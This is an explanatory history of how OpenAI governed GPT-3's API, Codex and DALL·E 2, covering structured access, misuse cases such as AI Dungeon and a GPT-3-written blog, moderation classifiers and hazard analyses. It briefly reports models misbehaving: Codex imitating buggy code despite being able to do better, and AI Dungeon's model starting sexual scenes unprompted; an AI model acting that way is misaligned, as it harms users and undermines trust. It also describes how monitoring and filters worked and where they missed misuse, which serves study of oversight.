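Cameron traced the API to early January 2020, though he was not certain of the date. Staff could already talk to GPT-2 through a Slack chatbot. Some researchers wanted a proper service for the larger models, because they had noticed that the more colleagues tried a model, the more they all learned about it. He said the purpose was to speed up OpenAI's own research, and he did not think the API had started "as a commercial thing".

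Fairly soon, people at OpenAI realised that the tool might be good enough to sell. The company had taken $1 billion from Microsoft the previous summer, and Cameron said this gave it "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Showing that it could make money would also help its relationship with Microsoft. If his dates are right, colleagues were turning GPT-3 into a product while the paper was being held back.

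In Cameron's account, no safety employee proposed the API. This carries some weight because he belonged to the policy team, had readily credited it with the decision to withhold GPT-2, and would have had reason to credit it with the API too. But he was recalling informal conversations, and someone on another team might have dated the commercial idea earlier or remembered more talk of misuse.

OpenAI still had a research purpose for the API after it went on sale. In its launch announcement, OpenAI invited people to build products with it or to "help us explore the strengths and limits of this technology". OpenAI's researchers had tried to get GPT-3 to write software, and Cameron said that customers then got much better code out of it than the researchers had.

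In Tech Brew's interview *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman stressed the commercial side, describing GPT-3 and its API as the company's first general-purpose system that was "immediately commercially valuable". He later said that OpenAI had broken the usual rule that a start-up should begin with a problem to solve (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI ignored the ‘have a problem to solve’ rule*). That fits Cameron's account, in which the technology came before the business.

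### Who made GPT-3 famous

The API undid the researchers' effort to keep GPT-3 quiet. According to Google's figures, worldwide searches for "GPT-3" in 2020 peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July, nearly two months after the paper and more than five weeks after the API's launch. Shevlane also downloaded about 63,000 tweets mentioning GPT-3 that were posted between 12 and 22 July. Their number rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours around 20 July, or roughly 3,000 with retweets. The most popular were from early API users showing that GPT-3 could write working code.

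He does not rely heavily on the tweet counts, because Twitter did not disclose whether it had given him every relevant tweet. The sample also covers only eleven days, so it cannot show how much discussion the paper caused in May. But the search figures cover most of the year, and they match the tweets on when interest rose sharply. GPT-3 became widely known once outsiders could try the model and show others what it did, rather than through the paper or OpenAI's announcement.

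Shevlane attributes the contradiction to different parts of OpenAI handling GPT-3 as a research project and as a product. The researchers wanted little attention, but a product nobody had heard of would have failed. OpenAI launched the API anyway, so the commercial plan prevailed over the researchers' caution on this point. It is unclear from the interviews whether anyone debated this beforehand or whether the company failed to foresee how excited its customers would be.

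### The theory of structured access

Shevlane set out the theory behind his analysis in *Structured Access*. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool they can use. An API lets them use the tool, within limits, without giving them the file.

The developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what, through rules, filters and monitoring. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building a version without them. Use controls do little on their own, because anyone with the weights can bypass them.

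By this definition, the staged release of GPT-2 was not structured access, because anyone who downloaded a version could use it however they liked. Shevlane calls this selective disclosure, and he thinks it suits AI models badly because a model has no separate harmful part to leave out, whereas a doctor can disclose one fact about a patient and keep another private. When Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT, for example, they omitted the code that produced its text because they worried about offensive replies. Users couldn't run the chatbot without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it in full.

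### Why copies of GPT-3 were slow to appear

An API prevents misuse only if people cannot easily get a similar model elsewhere. In 2019, copies of GPT-2 appeared within months, some made by students. OpenAI used more than a hundred times as much computation to train GPT-3. About two years later, in February 2022, Shevlane still could not find an openly available model of the same size.

Leahy's experience shows why GPT-3 was hard to reproduce. He had changed his mind about openness and now wanted outside researchers to be able to study the model, so he helped to lead EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteers trying to build a copy. GPT-2 would generally fit on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train such models, but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which took skilled engineering. Google had supplied free computing for Leahy's GPT-2 copy but could not spare enough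 for this one, and by December 2020 the group was close to giving up. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, then offered its processors, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed its orders. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion the following February, but GPT-3 was still almost nine times larger than the second model.

OpenAI's staff had expected less protection than this. Cameron called the company's lead "tiny" and guessed it would last "a year, at best". Robin worried that an open copy would undercut OpenAI's rules, particularly among the least scrupulous users. But Robin thought a few companies and governments would probably have a relatively big lead in the long run, at least in some areas. If experiments came to cost billions of dollars, nobody could get that much computing as a favour from a cloud provider.

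The approach could work even if other companies had such models, as long as they also restricted them. Two competitors, Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel, sold access through APIs and adopted very similar rules. Shevlane found places in AI21's terms of use where the company's own name linked to OpenAI's Charter. Robin said that OpenAI had published its documentation partly to influence how others thought about governing language models. Policy staff had also hoped to set an example with GPT-2, but with GPT-3, competitors could make money by following OpenAI's example.

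The cost of training protected OpenAI's revenue for the same reason that it hindered misuse. So did the API's limits on usage and on how much detail customers could see about the model's predictions. With enough output from GPT-3, a customer could train an imitation, though Robin thought that only one of the largest customers could do this, and only by deceiving OpenAI on a large scale. Any company selling a valuable model would have had reason to set such limits, so they are weak evidence of how much OpenAI cared about safety.

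### Judging single applications

With GPT-2, OpenAI could only decide whether to release a whole model, or at best which size to release first. A smaller model is worse at writing propaganda, but also at everything else. With the API, the company could allow a tool that sorted customer emails and refuse one that wrote political messages, even though both ran on the same model. Shevlane considers this a great improvement over GPT-2's staged release, because OpenAI no longer had to give up good uses to prevent bad ones.

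Shevlane also argues that the new controls changed which risks OpenAI considered. In 2019 the company had worried mostly about fake text spreading across the internet. Its rules for GPT-3 also covered medical diagnosis, the extraction of personal information, and the classification of people by protected characteristics such as race. GPT-2 could probably have been used for some of these purposes, but OpenAI could not prevent that after it published the weights, so it had less reason to discuss them. Shevlane acknowledges two other explanations: GPT-3 was more capable, and OpenAI had had longer to think. Comparing the two releases cannot separate these explanations from his own, but it suggests that the risks a company considers depend partly on which ones it can act on.

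Finer distinctions between permitted and forbidden uses were very hard to write into legal terms. Cameron said that OpenAI did not mind if Shevlane showed GPT-3 to friends or quoted it in a paper, but it would mind if he put the model on a screen behind him at a public talk and asked it about Muhammad.

### Learning from use and withdrawing access

Staged release and the API both let OpenAI learn from how people used its models, but they carried different risks. OpenAI could not take back a version of GPT-2 after publishing it. The small versions were also an imperfect guide to the large ones, because people might misuse the large ones in new ways, which was why OpenAI had held them back.

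The API let OpenAI offer its largest model immediately and tighten the rules later. Shevlane relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, named after the technology policy scholar David Collingridge, which is that people usually learn how a technology affects society only after it has spread too far to control. The API eased this problem because OpenAI learned about uses sooner and could still stop them.

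If OpenAI banned a use of GPT-3 that it had previously allowed, it would disrupt paying customers who had built businesses on that use. Shevlane expected that the company would usually ask a developer to change an application and only rarely shut it down. OpenAI therefore had the least control over GPT-3 where the most money depended on it. This problem did not arise with GPT-2, which had no customers.

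By March 2021 customers were generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day, far more than OpenAI's staff could read. Cameron wanted software to do 95% of the monitoring. His colleagues had built a classifier that recognised political text, so that they could notice if somebody was using GPT-3 to write propaganda for an American presidential election. OpenAI also gave developers safety tools, such as one that detected toxic text. Cameron assumed that most developers were "well-intentioned but lazy" and would use a safeguard if it made their work easier.

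### The regular meeting on API cases

The clearest evidence in the interviews that safety staff took part in running the API is Robin's statement that people from "policy, safety, etc" had a standing meeting about issues with it. If they had doubts about an application, they might ask its developer for test accounts and try to misuse it themselves. They could also check automatically whether developers kept some promises, such as beginning every request with an agreed set of instructions.

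A standing meeting implies that staff consulted each other routinely, which is more than the public documents show. They mention "safety specialists" but don't explain how they worked. Robin did not say when the meetings began or what happened when safety staff and Applied, the product division, disagreed. Influence over one customer's chatbot is also much less than influence over whether to sell GPT-3 at all.

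### Objections to control through an API

The most obvious objection to an API is that it lets a private company decide what everyone else may do with a powerful technology. Shevlane takes this seriously, especially where the company profits from selling access. He replies that publishing a model would not give the public that power either, because each user could do as they wished but would have no say in what others did. If models sit behind APIs, a government can require the companies that run them to enforce its rules, whereas it would struggle to find everyone who had downloaded a copy. Cameron agreed that small companies like OpenAI should not be making these decisions, and said OpenAI had to because there was no adequate regulation. That defence depends on governments eventually stepping in, and until they do, the company both sells access and sets the rules for using it.

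The API made GPT-3 easier for academics to study than GPT-2 had been during its staged release, when OpenAI had to trust each group with a copy. In the conversation that probably took place in November 2020, Cameron said that more than 15 universities were already using the API. OpenAI gave academics free access, and one group used so much that it ranked as the third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks. But researchers complained that outsiders could not inspect the model's weights, internal activity or training data. Leahy thought that almost everything interesting about GPT-3 happened inside it, before it produced any text, and that researchers needed to understand this to make later systems safe. Robin answered that researchers could start with smaller, public models, because much about them was still unexplained. Their disagreement depends on whether lessons from small models carry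 over to large ones, and the interviews contain no evidence on that.

### A safety measure or a product?

Robin saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2", which supports reading it as a safety measure that also made money. In 2019 OpenAI had wanted to let people use a model while preventing misuse but lacked the means, which the API provided. The election classifier and the regular meeting show that staff put real work into preventing misuse. Giving academics free access also cost OpenAI money, but it brought the company useful research and reduced the pressure to publish the model.

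Cameron's chronology fits better with the other reading, that OpenAI wanted a product and the safety benefits were a bonus. Researchers built a tool for themselves, colleagues saw that it could sell, and the agreement with Microsoft gave them a reason to try. OpenAI wrote down most of its safety rules only after launch. Shevlane concludes that the API was "a product of the lab's commercial incentives" and that OpenAI seized the chance to govern GPT-3 "almost by accident". Robin's remark is consistent with this, because someone can recognise a solution to an old problem in a tool built for another purpose.

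Which reading is right also depends on what OpenAI would have done without an API. If it would have published the weights, the API prevented a good deal of potential misuse. Shevlane guesses that it would not have published them, at least until somebody else had released a very similar model. The delayed paper and the experience with GPT-2 make this plausible. If he is right, the alternative was to keep GPT-3 inside the company, and the API gave far more people access to it.

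These interviews suggest that commercial interest explains when OpenAI released GPT-3, and that safety staff had more influence on the conditions of release. OpenAI had delayed the paper out of concern that GPT-3's success would encourage other laboratories to build more powerful systems. The API's rules, which dealt with spam, propaganda and bad medical advice, could not prevent this, and the publicity from the API probably encouraged those laboratories further.

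## Misuse observed once GPT-3 was in use

OpenAI wrote its first rules for the API before it had seen much of how customers used GPT-3, so its staff had to guess which kinds of misuse would matter. They worried most about influence operations, in which a government or other group covertly tries to sway public opinion. OpenAI had studied these since 2018.

In March 2022, after staff had watched the API for two years, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, by Miles Brundage and seven colleagues. The company had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Staff had not foreseen some of these uses, and had foreseen others but not expected them to be so common. The post gives two examples, spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

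The eight employees also admitted that they had filtered GPT-3's training text too lightly, reacted slowly where they had no clear policy, and relied on academic tests that did not match the misuse they saw. Some tests covered only one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped everything under "toxicity". Few captured erotic content, which staff had found accompanied misuse. OpenAI had also run several internal studies of its models' social effects, but these often "raised more questions than answers".

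None of this shows that disinformation was rare, because competent propaganda may be hard to tell from any other article, whereas an advertisement for a miracle cure is easy to recognise from its text. A student had demonstrated this difficulty within weeks of the API's launch.

### Liam Porr's blog

In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human blogger. He had no access to the API, so he found a PhD student who did. MultiLingual's *The GPT-3 AI Language Model Might Be on Your Newsfeed* describes how Porr wrote a script for the student to run, which gave GPT-3 a headline and an introduction and asked for several versions of the rest. Porr chose one of roughly five to ten, edited it very little, added a photograph and published it on a blog called Adolos.

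Porr kept this up for two weeks, publishing about one self-help post a day. The blog drew more than 26,000 visitors and 60 subscribers. One post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. OpenAI did not intervene, and the experiment ended when he decided to stop.

OpenAI said publicly at the time that it had individually vetted the API's users, but vetting the PhD student did not stop Porr. Monitoring the text would not have helped much either, because OpenAI could not see where it was published. Porr later told an interviewer that nothing in such posts would look wrong to OpenAI, and that they became a problem only because they appeared on a blog without a label saying that GPT-3 had written them.

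Some press coverage exaggerated the blog's significance. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) argued that many stories about GPT-3 misrepresented what it could do, and attributed the problems with this one mostly to people. Porr supplied the subject, headline and opening, and picked the best of several attempts. Only about one visitor in 430 subscribed. The blog is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 could run a propaganda outlet by itself. It is much better evidence of a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, because a student with borrowed access reached thousands of readers unnoticed, and a professional propagandist would not have admitted it afterwards.

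Cameron, the employee who had described the API's origins, said that OpenAI responded to this and other incidents by giving developers much more guidance on what was appropriate. The guidance would have done little to deter dishonest users, though it may have helped with careless ones.

### AI Dungeon

The largest known case of misuse involved Latitude, a prominent OpenAI customer. By early 2021, some players of its story game, AI Dungeon, were using the game to produce sexual stories about children.

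Accounts differ on who noticed first. Latitude says on AI Dungeon's help page *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned of players publishing such stories and then approached OpenAI. According to Utah Business, OpenAI's team raised the problem with Latitude. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team, wrote in an October 2025 New York Times essay, syndicated by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that he discovered it. He does not name the game, but his description fits AI Dungeon. The accounts may all be partly right, since Latitude could see what players published, while OpenAI could also see text they kept private.

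Adler cites an analysis that found more than 30% of players' conversations "explicitly lewd", though he does not say who carried it out. If the figure is roughly right, OpenAI had overlooked a very common use of a service it was supposed to be monitoring. Robin, the other employee who had spoken about the API under a pseudonym, said the company had been "ahead of the curve" on political content but was "somewhat surprised" by the lewd conversations.

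OpenAI also lacked a clear rule against sexual material about children. Utah Business described the stories as violations of OpenAI's terms of service, but Latitude says OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit such material. Adler recalls that OpenAI had no content policy when he joined in December 2020, which supports Latitude's account. OpenAI then let Latitude choose between quickly building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude built its own because it believed OpenAI might otherwise shut it down.

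Latitude began testing the filter on 26 April 2021 without warning players, as it acknowledged in a statement quoted by Vice. Altman said, "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one." But the filter worked badly. It flagged harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and the software automatically banned some players who had done nothing wrong. To comply with OpenAI's policy, Latitude also had to have people read players' stories, which players protested was an invasion of privacy. They had some reason to worry, because an outsider had got into Latitude's systems the week before the test, according to AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability*.

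Some players had not written the offending passages themselves. Latitude had fine-tuned its version of the model on text that included unsafe material. After removing that material and training a new model, Latitude concluded that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too. The game could therefore write a forbidden scene unprompted and get the player banned for it. Adler recalls that the AI sometimes started the sexual encounters. Both accounts are consistent with *Lessons learned*, which admits that the training text was only lightly filtered.

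The effort to detect the stories caused a privacy breach. On 27 May Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous forum. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor at Taskup, a firm working for OpenAI's data-labelling supplier. The contractor's job was to label text so that OpenAI could identify sexual content involving children, and Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the supplier. Latitude delayed telling players, partly on legal advice and partly because OpenAI required it to get approval for all its communications.

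In August 2021 Latitude stopped having people read the stories. According to an update quoted by Techdirt, it also agreed with OpenAI on a new approach that would produce fewer incorrect flags and let players carry on after setting off OpenAI's filter. Latitude wrote its help pages after moving to another main supplier, when it had reason to shift blame onto OpenAI, but in them it also admits to a rushed filter, badly screened data and poor communication with players.

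### From readers to classifiers

In March 2021, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day, more than any company could have reviewed manually. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours, without pausing to rest or assess the text, would get through 120,000 words. Reviewing everything would therefore have taken 37,500 readers every day, about 200 times the number of people on OpenAI's staff a few months earlier.

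Reviewing a random 1% sample would still have taken 375 people and would have missed most of the rare cases. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At the second rate, someone would need to read almost 590,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 100 threats.

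OpenAI therefore trained classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a piece of text is to fall into a forbidden category. To get started on categories with few examples, the researchers had GPT-3 write some. They then improved the classifier in rounds:

1. They drew a large random sample of real API traffic, masked personal information and had the current classifier score each piece of text.
2. They selected some pieces at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
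3. They adjusted the mix to make it more varied, and people labelled the selected text according to detailed instructions.
4. They trained the classifier on the new labels and started again.

This method yielded up to 22 times more harmful examples than random sampling. Publicly available collections of abusive text were a poor substitute because they were mostly short passages from sources like Twitter and Wikipedia, while API customers sent much longer prompts.

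An early version of the classifier labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The researchers responded with 69,000 artificial examples that paired insulting descriptions with either groups of people or harmless objects such as a black blanket. The average score for finding hateful text without raising false alarms rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was still far from reliable.

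The rarity of self-harm prompts also makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of self-harm content and wrongly flags only 1% of everything else. At the rate the researchers found, 400 in a million prompts would involve self-harm, and the classifier would catch 360. It would also flag nearly 10,000 other prompts, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. A company can raise the threshold and miss more real cases, or pay people to check the flags, which brings back the privacy problem that angered AI Dungeon's players.

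Sandhini Agarwal, Tyna Eloundou and Adler co-wrote *Lessons learned* and also worked on the classifier paper, so some of the people who studied misuse helped to build the tools for dealing with it. OpenAI offered the classifier to developers as its Moderation endpoint. It also used its in-house classifiers to filter the training data for later models, which addressed one of the failings the staff had admitted.

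### What OpenAI counted

Despite this monitoring, OpenAI published very few numbers. *Lessons learned* gives "hundreds of actors" as its main count but does not specify whether an actor was a customer or one of a customer's users. It also omits how many accounts OpenAI closed, how many it closed by mistake, and how long it took to catch people. Tens of thousands of developers were using the API by March 2021, so hundreds of offenders could mean that misuse was uncommon or that OpenAI caught only a small part of it.

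The rates in the classifier paper do not settle this. If GPT-3's answers averaged 100 words, 4.5 billion words a day would mean 45 million prompts. At a rate of 0.017%, more than 7,000 of those prompts a day would contain threatening, hateful content. This is a rough illustration because the word count and the percentage come from different times, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the average length of an answer. Some of those prompts may have had innocent purposes, such as testing a filter.

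In March 2022 the eight employees wrote that OpenAI was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. A few months later OpenAI joined Cohere and AI21 Labs in recommending that developers publicly disclose what they learn about safety and misuse. *Lessons learned* partly meets that standard, because it was unusually open for a company writing about a product it sells. But it gives conclusions without the data behind them, and a count of the people OpenAI caught would leave out those it didn't, such as Porr.

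The same gap weakens the finding that limiting the length of GPT-3's output had little effect on violations. OpenAI based this finding on a trial with a small number of customers and did not publish the results. The limits were aimed at influence operations, which are among the hardest kinds of misuse to recognise. If staff could not detect such an operation, they could not tell from the trial whether longer outputs helped it. The finding may still be right, but little published evidence supports it.

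### Tighter rules on content, looser rules on applications

Staff findings led OpenAI both to tighten and to loosen its rules. After AI Dungeon, OpenAI explicitly banned sexual content involving children and, following what Adler calls months of debate over user freedom, erotica in general. OpenAI's content guidelines of November 2021 fit that timing. OpenAI's stated reason then was a lack of reliable tools. Adler's essay mentions this but puts more emphasis on users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots. He wrote it to oppose OpenAI's plan to allow erotica again, which may have influenced his emphasis.

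These bans are fairly good evidence of the safety staff's influence. Any company would have acted against sexual stories about children, for legal reasons and to protect its reputation, but the wider ban also turned away a popular use of the product.

Better tools also let OpenAI relax its rules. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, Adler recalled that OpenAI's early content filter was very inaccurate. He found that he could enforce the rules better and inconvenience customers less by changing the scores at which the filter raised an alarm. He agreed with the interviewer that OpenAI had become more permissive over the years, partly because it could be more precise, but he said its philosophy had also changed. When a competitor allowed something without a safeguard, OpenAI took that into account in deciding whether to allow it too, reasoning that one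 more company would add little risk. Adler warned that companies could keep loosening their safeguards in response to one another. He had by then left OpenAI and become a public critic, but he called the reasoning fair enough, so he does not seem to have been trying to make OpenAI look bad.

Between 2020 and 2022 OpenAI came to rely less on restricting the form of applications and more on checking the text that passed through them. This suited the problem it had found in AI Dungeon, where the text itself broke the rules, better than the misuse that staff had originally feared. The 2022 classifier covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It had no category for disinformation or medical spam, and it would not have flagged Porr's advice on overthinking.

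## Risk analyses before Codex and DALL·E 2

OpenAI's staff learned about much of GPT-3's misuse only after customers had started using the model. For its two main releases between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the company published analyses of what might go wrong. One set of papers covered Codex, the model behind the programming tool GitHub Copilot, and a shorter document accompanied the image generator DALL·E 2. The DALL·E 2 analysis is much more clearly linked to what OpenAI did with the product.

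### Codex and GitHub Copilot

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a set of GPT models fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. On a test of 164 small programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, used a separate production version of Codex in Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. It opened a limited preview of Copilot in late June 2021 and put it on general sale a year later. The Codex paper, which includes a summary of the hazard analysis, came out in July 2021, just after the preview began, so outsiders had no chance to criticise the analysis beforehand. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022)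 set out the full method a year after the Codex paper.

OpenAI's staff had probably done much of the work earlier. Heidy Khlaaf, the 2022 paper's first author, had already moved to another company when the Codex paper appeared, and both papers describe her contribution as work done at OpenAI. Chen and colleagues also mention that work on deploying the production models informed some of their findings. But neither paper dates the analysis or identifies who read it before the preview.

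### How the hazard analysis worked

Engineers use hazard analysis for systems whose failure could kill people. Khlaaf and colleagues adapted it to a language model, taking their probability scale from a US Department of Defense standard. The analysis went as follows:

1. They tested what Codex could do, because nobody yet knew its limits. It could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it could not design a large system with many parts.
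2. They listed hazards by source, including the uses people might find for Codex, its alignment, the design of the product, the law, security and the economy.
3. They rated the severity of each hazard from 1 (catastrophic, such as a death) to 4 (minor), and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They had too little data to calculate probabilities, so they relied on judgment.
4. They looked up the combination in a risk index, which determined whether the risk was acceptable and who had to approve it.
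5. They proposed controls, rated the hazard again and chose a way to check that the controls worked, such as red teaming.

The most severe of the paper's three simplified examples was that somebody might use Codex to build a weapons system. The paper rated this risk 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could write only small pieces of such a system. Under the index, a 1E risk was acceptable with management review.

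The other two hazards were that Codex would write biased code, such as a program that assumes everyone is either male or female, and that it would respond to a programmer's bugs by adding more. Both rated 2B, meaning critical and probable. Under the index, a 2B risk was unacceptable, and operations had to stop until someone fixed the problem. With controls such as usage policies, documentation and security tools, both hazards fell to 2C, a risk that upper management could decide to accept.

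That difference depends on changing the rating from "probable" to "occasional", which no measurement supports. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that it was still unclear how much each control reduces a risk. A company in a hurry could easily convince itself that the lower rating was justified, though nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff did so. Under the index, upper management also made the final decision on a 2C risk, and safety staff had no veto.

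Many of the proposed controls resembled those on the GPT-3 API, such as rate limits, filters and monitoring. Others were specific to code. A short delay between suggestions might encourage programmers to read them, and the software could wait until someone had typed "fem" before offering "female". Khlaaf and colleagues did not rank the controls, but they advised developers to make the remaining risk as low as "reasonably practicable", a principle that weighs each control's benefit against its cost.

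### What the Codex tests found

Chen and colleagues had firmer evidence for some of these hazards. To study bugs, they gave Codex prompts with three solved problems before each new one. When the solutions contained subtle mistakes, Codex wrote worse code than when they were correct. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The gap was wider for larger models, so making Codex bigger would probably not have closed it. The researchers called this misalignment, because Codex was able to write better code but imitated the bad code in its prompt. One remedy they suggested was RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

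OpenAI researchers asked Codex for code to set up encryption and collected about 30,000 samples. A significant fraction used settings that experts agree are insecure. Programmers in a hurry might not notice, so "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" treats over-reliance on Codex as one of the main risks.

Codex was less useful to criminals. It was poor at writing attacks on databases, and worse than even basic existing tools at finding security flaws. It could easily write a program to encrypt every file in a folder, which could form part of an extortion scheme, but experienced programmers could write that themselves. The researchers concluded that Codex did not make malware materially easier to create, and that rate limits and monitoring could manage the threat in the near term.

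These findings are useful, but it is hard to point to anything they changed. Chen and colleagues tested research models without the filters a product might have, and cautioned that their analysis was not a full account of any product's safety features. They described safeguards that "may help" without reporting which ones Copilot used. Copilot was also GitHub's product, so OpenAI's safety staff may have had little say over it. OpenAI added guidance on generating code to its own API rules in August 2021, a month after the paper, but nothing in the change log connects the two.

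### Outside testers and the first users of DALL·E 2

OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and published a system card, *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*, describing the system's risks and the safeguards against them. According to the text in the AI Incident Database, the card warned that without enough safeguards people could use such models for "deceptive and otherwise harmful content". OpenAI still publishes system cards for its image generators, such as the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

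In February, before the preview, OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL·E 2. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that one of their main recommendations was to limit the first release to trusted users, and that OpenAI did so. This was a change from GPT-3, which outside researchers had tested for bias while customers were already using it. When Vox's reporter asked Sandhini Agarwal of the policy team about that in 2021, she answered that "maybe that should change for future models". The change is some of the better evidence that safety staff influenced how OpenAI released its products. Agarwal's remark does not show that she caused it, but it does show that someone on the policy team was open to it a year earlier.

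The trusted group was small, and OpenAI had not chosen most of its members for their expertise. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* put it at up to 400 people: about 200 OpenAI employees, 165 "company friends" (including board members and a few Microsoft employees), only ten creatives, and a few researchers. These people were unlikely to embarrass the company, but they were a poor sample of DALL·E 2's later users, especially those who might abuse it.

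Members of the group could use DALL·E 2 only for non-commercial purposes. The rules banned violent, pornographic and political images, and users could not ask for recognisable people by name, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Each image carried a watermark, though users could potentially crop it out.

### Filtering the training data

OpenAI had filtered GPT-3's training text only lightly and then relied on rules for customers. For DALL·E 2, it removed violent and sexual images before training. OpenAI explained in a post on these measures that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget something it has learned. Staff therefore set the filter to catch nearly all such images, even if it also removed many harmless ones. The filter removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images had not broken any rule.

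The filter also strengthened a bias towards men. Staff compared two versions of an earlier image model, one trained on filtered images and one on unfiltered images. When they asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, but the filtered version produced almost only men. The collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so the filter removed more pictures of women. After filtering, the word "woman" appeared 14% less frequently in the captions, while "man" appeared only 6% less frequently.

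Staff corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so each remaining dog should count twice. For the real collection, staff trained a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that an image came from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one, and gave the image a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). An image with a probability of 0.8 counted four times. Afterwards "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original frequency. The weighting undid the bias the filter had added but not the bias already in the collection.

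OpenAI also wanted to stop the model from reproducing its training images. In a test with 50,000 prompts, staff found a few hundred copies, almost all of them simple graphics that appeared many times in the training data with small variations. They removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the images, retrained the model, and found no copies. People who compared the results slightly preferred the new model. Since this step improved the product and reduced the risk of copyright claims, OpenAI had good reason to take it without pressure from safety staff. The filter for violent and sexual images is better evidence of their influence, because it removed usable data and created a problem that OpenAI then had to fix.

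### How OpenAI widened access

On 18 May 2022 OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers had confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been at most about 450 confirmed violations. This rate is low, but most of these users were employees and friends of the company, who had little reason to break its rules.

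Jang also wrote that OpenAI had asked users not to share photorealistic images that included faces while it worked on the model's biases, and that it planned to keep this rule for now.

Nine weeks after setting a limit of 1,000 new DALL·E 2 users a week, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people "over the coming weeks". If it had kept to that limit, it had tested its safeguards on fewer than 10,000 new users in that time. It also started charging for extra images and let users sell what they made.

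OpenAI justified the expansion by citing what it had learned from the preview. It had made its filters more accurate, and it now rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. It had also begun varying the race and gender of people in images when a prompt did not specify them. OpenAI reported that, in its own evaluation, this made users 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. It gave a figure only for this last improvement and did not update the violation rate from May.

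The ban on uploading faces ended in September. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) reported that OpenAI, in an email to users, cited improvements to its safety system and requests from customers, including a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL·E to help patients picture their results. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) quoted the company as saying it had built "new detection and response techniques" against misuse. Slashdot's *OpenAI Begins Allowing Users To Edit Faces With DALL-E 2* noted that users could already share generated faces by then.

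SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported that OpenAI ended the waiting list about a week later, on 28 September. The company again credited stronger filters and better detection. It did not mention competitors, although anyone had been able to download the rival generator Stable Diffusion since August and use it without following OpenAI's rules. Developers could build DALL·E into their own products from 3 November, when it had more than 3 million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

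The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts the preview in March and the beta in June, both a month too early. The dates in the table come from the individual announcements and press reports.

| Release | Risk | Safeguard | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Buggy, insecure or biased code | Recommended: human review, documentation, filters | Use in Copilot not documented |
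| Codex | Help with cybercrime | Recommended: rate limits, monitoring | Use in Copilot not documented |
| DALL·E 2 | Unforeseen misuse | Small trusted group, then a waiting list | April to 28 September 2022, with wider access from 18 May |
| DALL·E 2 | Fake images of real people | Ban on uploading realistic faces | Until about 20 September 2022 |
| DALL·E 2 | Biased images of people | Request not to share photorealistic faces | In force on 18 May 2022; ended by September |
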